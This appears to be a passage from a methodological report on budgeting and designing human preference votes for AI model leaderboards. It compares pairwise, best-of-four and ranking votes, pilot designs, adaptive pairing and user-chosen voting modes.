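Suppose an evaluator wants a standard error of about 0.1 logits, or 17 Elo points, on the score of each of 20 near-equal models. An even pairwise vote gives 0.25 units of information about each model in it, so each model needs about 400 votes. Since each vote involves two models, the total is about 4,000 votes. Dividing this total by the value of each K-wise vote gives the other rows.

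The hours in the table are based on the illustrative voting times given earlier for images and long texts. Those for the two-choice forms are based on an assumed 36 seconds for images and 272 seconds for texts.

| Vote form | Votes | Outputs generated | Rater hours, images | Rater hours, long texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair | 4,000 | 8,000 | 30 | 157 |
| Best of four | 2,670 | 10,700 | 24 | 193 |
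| Top two of four | 1,410 | 5,650 | 14 | 107 |
| Best and worst of four | 1,120 | 4,460 | 11 | 84 |
| Ranking of four | 1,040 | 4,170 | 12 | 84 |

Compared with pairwise votes, rankings cut the time for images by more than half and the number of outputs by almost half. This advantage depends on careful raters. If raters choose the second and third places only half as reliably as the first, an evaluator who uses an ordinary fit needs about 2,100 rankings. These take 23 hours for images and 170 hours for texts, so pairwise votes are then faster for texts.

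Counting the pairs implied by each ranking would make this budget much too small. *Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification* (2025) proposes ranking small groups of texts as a cheaper alternative to comparing every pair, and counts a ranking of k texts as k(k−1)/2 comparisons. By that count, a ranking of four equals six comparisons, so 667 rankings would replace the 4,000 pairwise votes, but the evaluator needs 1,040.

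Even the full budget is too small to rank 20 near-equal models reliably. A standard error of 0.1 logits on each score gives a standard error of about 0.14 logits, or 24 Elo points, on the gap between two models. Reducing the error on every gap to 0.1 logits takes 7,600 pairwise votes, 5,070 best-of-four votes or 1,980 rankings. Large arenas have the same problem. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites a snapshot of Arena's math leaderboard from October 2026 in which the top model could have ranked anywhere from 1 to 29.

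### How to run the pilot

The pilot should compare vote forms on the same prompts and models, with a separate set of direct pairwise votes as a reference. For images, five hours of voting in each group gives about 670 pairwise votes, 550 best-of-four votes or 450 rankings.

1. Choose eight models from across the leaderboard, including two versions of the same model. Generate one output per model for each prompt and keep these outputs fixed.
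2. Assign raters at random to pairs, best-of-four, rankings or the reference pairs, and keep each rater in one group. Best-worst votes can replace one of the K-wise groups.
3. Log the time of every vote, including the wait for outputs, and every rater who leaves before finishing. To make the waits realistic, delay each fixed output by the time its model took to generate it.
4. Fit pairs with the Bradley-Terry model and K-wise votes with the Plackett-Luce likelihood. Compute error bars by resampling raters.
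5. Plot each group's scores against the reference scores and fit a straight line. A slope of 1 means that gaps between models are as wide as in direct votes.
6. Repeat one vote in five later in the session, with the outputs in new positions, and record how often the rater makes the same choice.

The slope matters because a narrow error bar doesn't prove that raters are careful. If they ranked at random, every model would get about the same score, with a small standard error around it. A fair measure of efficiency is therefore

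information per rater-hour = slope² / (standard error² × rater hours)

Suppose that after five hours, the pairwise group has a slope of 1 with a standard error of 0.136, and the ranking group has a slope of 0.8 with a standard error of 0.084. Pairs give 1/(0.136² × 5), or about 11 units per hour, and rankings give 0.64/(0.084² × 5), or about 18. Rankings are still better, even though the gaps have shrunk by a fifth.

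The formula also works for Gaussian noise. Best-mode gaps are then about 22 percent too wide, and the formula gives 1.22² × 1.5 = 2.2, the correct value of a best-of-four vote under that noise. The slope can't reveal a problem that affects only one or two models, so the evaluator should also look for models far from the line and check them for context effects and near-copies.

A pilot of this size can confirm a large advantage but not a small one. If the eight models' strengths have a standard deviation of about 0.7 logits, the slope has a standard error of roughly 0.1. This is precise enough to detect whether rankings of images are 2.6 times as efficient as pairs. Detecting a 23 percent advantage for best mode would take about seven times as many hours. The evaluator can measure times much more precisely than slopes, so if the best-mode slope is close to 1, deciding by time alone is reasonable.

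The four groups take 20 hours in all, almost as much as the image budget for 20 models. A pilot like this makes sense for an arena that will collect votes for months. In a single small study, the evaluator could instead collect rankings from the start, assign a tenth of raters to direct pairs, and switch everyone to pairs if the two sets of results disagree.

### Results that should change the choice

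With the times in the budget, rankings of images give more information per hour than pairs as long as their slope is above 0.62. For long texts, it has to be above 0.73. The pilot's own times will move these limits, which equal the square root of

(time per ranking) / (3.83 × time per pair)

| Result in the pilot | What to do |
|---|---|
| The slope for rankings is below the limit | Use pairs |
| Repeated rankings agree on the top places but not the lower ones | Use top-2 or best-of-four votes |
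| Raters repeat their best and worst picks but not the middle order | Use best-worst votes |
| Best-of-four votes take more than 1.5 times as long as pairs, with a slope near 1 | Drop best mode |
| Two versions of one model do worse in best mode than in direct votes | Keep them off the same screen, or use rankings |
| Many more visitors abandon the K-wise task | Compare information per visitor who starts |
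| Two forms are about equally efficient | Use pairs |

Pairs are the sensible choice in a near tie because they need no assumption about how a third or fourth output affects the vote.

The pilot also needs enough repeated votes. If raters make the same choice again 80 percent of the time in one group and 65 percent in another, the evaluator needs about 135 repeated votes in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Repeating one in five of the 670 pairwise votes gives 134, which is just enough.

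### Better pairwise voting

The pilot's pairwise group uses random pairs, but a platform can use earlier results to choose the next pair. This helps most when models differ widely. When they are nearly equal, as in the budget for 20 models, almost every pair is already an even match, so this helps little.

Simulated reductions in the number of comparisons can look much larger. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, tested a tournament that pairs items when the winner is hard to predict. With 100 items, the tournament needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, while a Bradley-Terry estimator with random pairs needed more than 17,500 to outperform it.

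Choosing better pairs can't alone explain a sevenfold reduction in votes. The items' values had a standard deviation of 200 Elo points, so a vote on a random pair gives about 0.17 units of information on average, ignoring ties, compared with 0.25 for an even match. Perfect pairing would give about 1.5 times as much information per vote. The rest of the reduction probably comes from how the baseline turned votes into scores. A 1.5-fold gain still matches the gain from best-of-four voting among equal models, and the rater looks at only two outputs.

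How items are paired also affects accuracy. Webb and Picinali (2025), in *Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation*, simulated listening tests with 8, 16 or 32 sounds. Their method, Sort-MST, links all the items in each round through pairs with similar scores. It gave the most accurate rankings, and its scores were about as accurate as those of a more complex Bayesian method. Repeated knockout tournaments did no better than random pairs. When judgements were very noisy, simple sorting methods could beat the Bayesian one, perhaps because noise made its predictions about which pair would be most useful less reliable.

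*Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues, 2026) also found that the best rule depends on noise. Choosing the pair with the most uncertain result worked best at low and moderate noise, while a rule designed to spread the scores apart gave better rankings at the highest noise. An evaluator who doesn't know how noisy the votes will be has little reason to prefer a complicated rule.

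*Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues, 2026) combines a sorting algorithm with a rule for when to stop collecting votes. Each model in a pair has a running total of evidence that starts at 1 and changes with every vote. Voting on the pair ends when either total reaches 20, which keeps the error rate to at most 5 percent, and the sorting algorithm then picks the next pair. This method produced accurate rankings with about 7 to 22 percent of the total evaluation budget.

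Close contests still need many votes. By their formula, a contest takes about 150 if the better model wins 60 percent of the time, 600 at 55 percent and 15,000 at 51 percent. A sort has to settle every contest it starts, even a close one, whereas a leaderboard can leave two models tied.

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues also choose prompts on which people are likely to have a clear preference. Suppose a model wins 90 percent of votes on half the prompts and 60 percent on the rest. By their formula, knowing these rates exactly when choosing prompts would cut the expected number of votes from about 23 to 21. This small gain is consistent with Lee's analysis, in which no way of allocating votes among prompts helps much when the difference between two models is spread over many kinds of prompt.

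Adaptive selection also gives frequently shown pairs more influence on the scores when people's preferences don't follow the Bradley-Terry model. Sargent and colleagues correct this by weighting each vote by 1 divided by the probability that the platform would choose that pair. *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), where people play two AI-made games and vote for the better one, uses the same kind of weight.

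The platform has to log these probabilities and keep them above zero, for example by choosing the pair at random for one vote in ten. With 20 models, which form 190 pairs, every pair then has at least a 1 in 1,900 chance of being chosen, and a vote on the least favoured pair can count ten times as much as under uniform pairing. Large weights widen the error bars, which reduces the benefit of adaptive selection.

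A platform can choose sets of four for K-wise votes adaptively, just as it can choose pairs, so a fair pilot would compare adaptive sets with adaptive pairs.

### Adding ratings

Evaluators can also combine pairwise votes with ratings, in which a person judges one output at a time. They can use a few ratings to identify the weak models, then use pairwise votes to tell the strong ones apart.

Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, simulated this with thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings and pairwise comparisons. Their algorithm chose between the two as results came in. It used most of the first half of the budget on ratings, then gradually moved to comparisons among items near the cutoff.

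The benefit of the mix depended on how much a comparison cost relative to a rating. At twice the cost, comparisons alone did about as well as the mix. When the cost rose to three times that of a rating, the loss from choosing the wrong items grew by 57 to 167 percent with comparisons alone, but by only 43 to 88 percent with the mix. Ratings alone always did worse than the mix. The budgets for picking a shortlist were small. With 40 items, the whole budget would cover only 53 comparisons at the higher cost.

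*The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in synthetic data. Mixing ratings with comparisons did better when comparisons cost more than ratings, accuracy at the top mattered most and early ratings guided the choice of pairs. When costs were equal and pairs were random, comparisons alone did slightly better.

In practice, a comparison may not take two or three times as long as a rating. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight people judged how well captions described images. A rating took about 10 seconds, much of it spent reading, and ratings and comparisons did not differ significantly in speed. If an arena sees the same result in its pilot, using ratings won't save time.

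Ratings also vary more between people. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) compared ratings with pairwise votes for expert judgements of visual quality. Individual experts' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 on a five-point scale, and one expert gave extreme scores 81 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for another. Rankings from pairwise votes agreed more closely with the group's consensus.

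Ratings are therefore most useful to an arena for screening many new models or for learning whether outputs are good enough to use. A platform that already knows which models are close in quality should spend its budget on comparisons.

### When users choose the mode themselves

K-Sort Arena lets users choose between best mode and rank mode, according to Li and colleagues. An analyst could fit all the votes together if every user followed the same Plackett-Luce model, but people who choose to rank may have different tastes from those who only pick the best.

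Suppose half the votes come from each mode. Rankers prefer model A to model B 60 percent of the time, and best-mode users prefer it 40 percent of the time, so the models are tied across all voters. But a ranking of four carries about 2.6 times as much information as a best-mode vote, so the joint fit gives the rankers more weight and puts A about 31 Elo points ahead, no matter how many votes are collected.

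The analyst should therefore fit the two modes separately first and compare the results model by model. The standard error of each difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. With 35 models, one or two differences will exceed twice their standard error by chance. If no more than two do, and none is very large, a joint fit is reasonable.

If all the gaps are narrower in rank mode by about the same proportion, the analyst can keep one set of strengths and multiply them by a scale factor for rank-mode votes. This adds one parameter to the fit and leaves the order of the models unchanged.

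If particular models do better in one mode, the platform can publish two leaderboards or average the two sets of scores with fixed weights. In the example, equal weights bring A and B level again, but the error bar is about 11 percent wider than in the joint fit. The weights should reflect whose preferences the leaderboard is meant to represent. Weighting by the number of votes gives more influence to people who vote often, so a platform that wants to represent its visitors should weight by the number of people instead.

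Inverse-probability weights, which Sargent and colleagues use for pairs, are less reliable here because the probability that a user will choose each mode is unknown. The platform could estimate it from the type of prompt, the device and the user's past votes, but the estimate wouldn't account for unrecorded tastes.

Users may also choose a mode after seeing the outputs. They may click an obvious winner and leave, but take the time to rank four close outputs. Rankings would then come mostly from close contests, and the gaps estimated from them would be too narrow. The platform can prevent this by fixing the mode before the outputs appear.

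Random assignment avoids most of these problems. A platform could assign the mode for one visit in ten and let users choose the rest of the time. Comparing the two sets of votes would show whether votes are biased when users choose the mode, as long as the platform also records who leaves when given a mode they didn't want.
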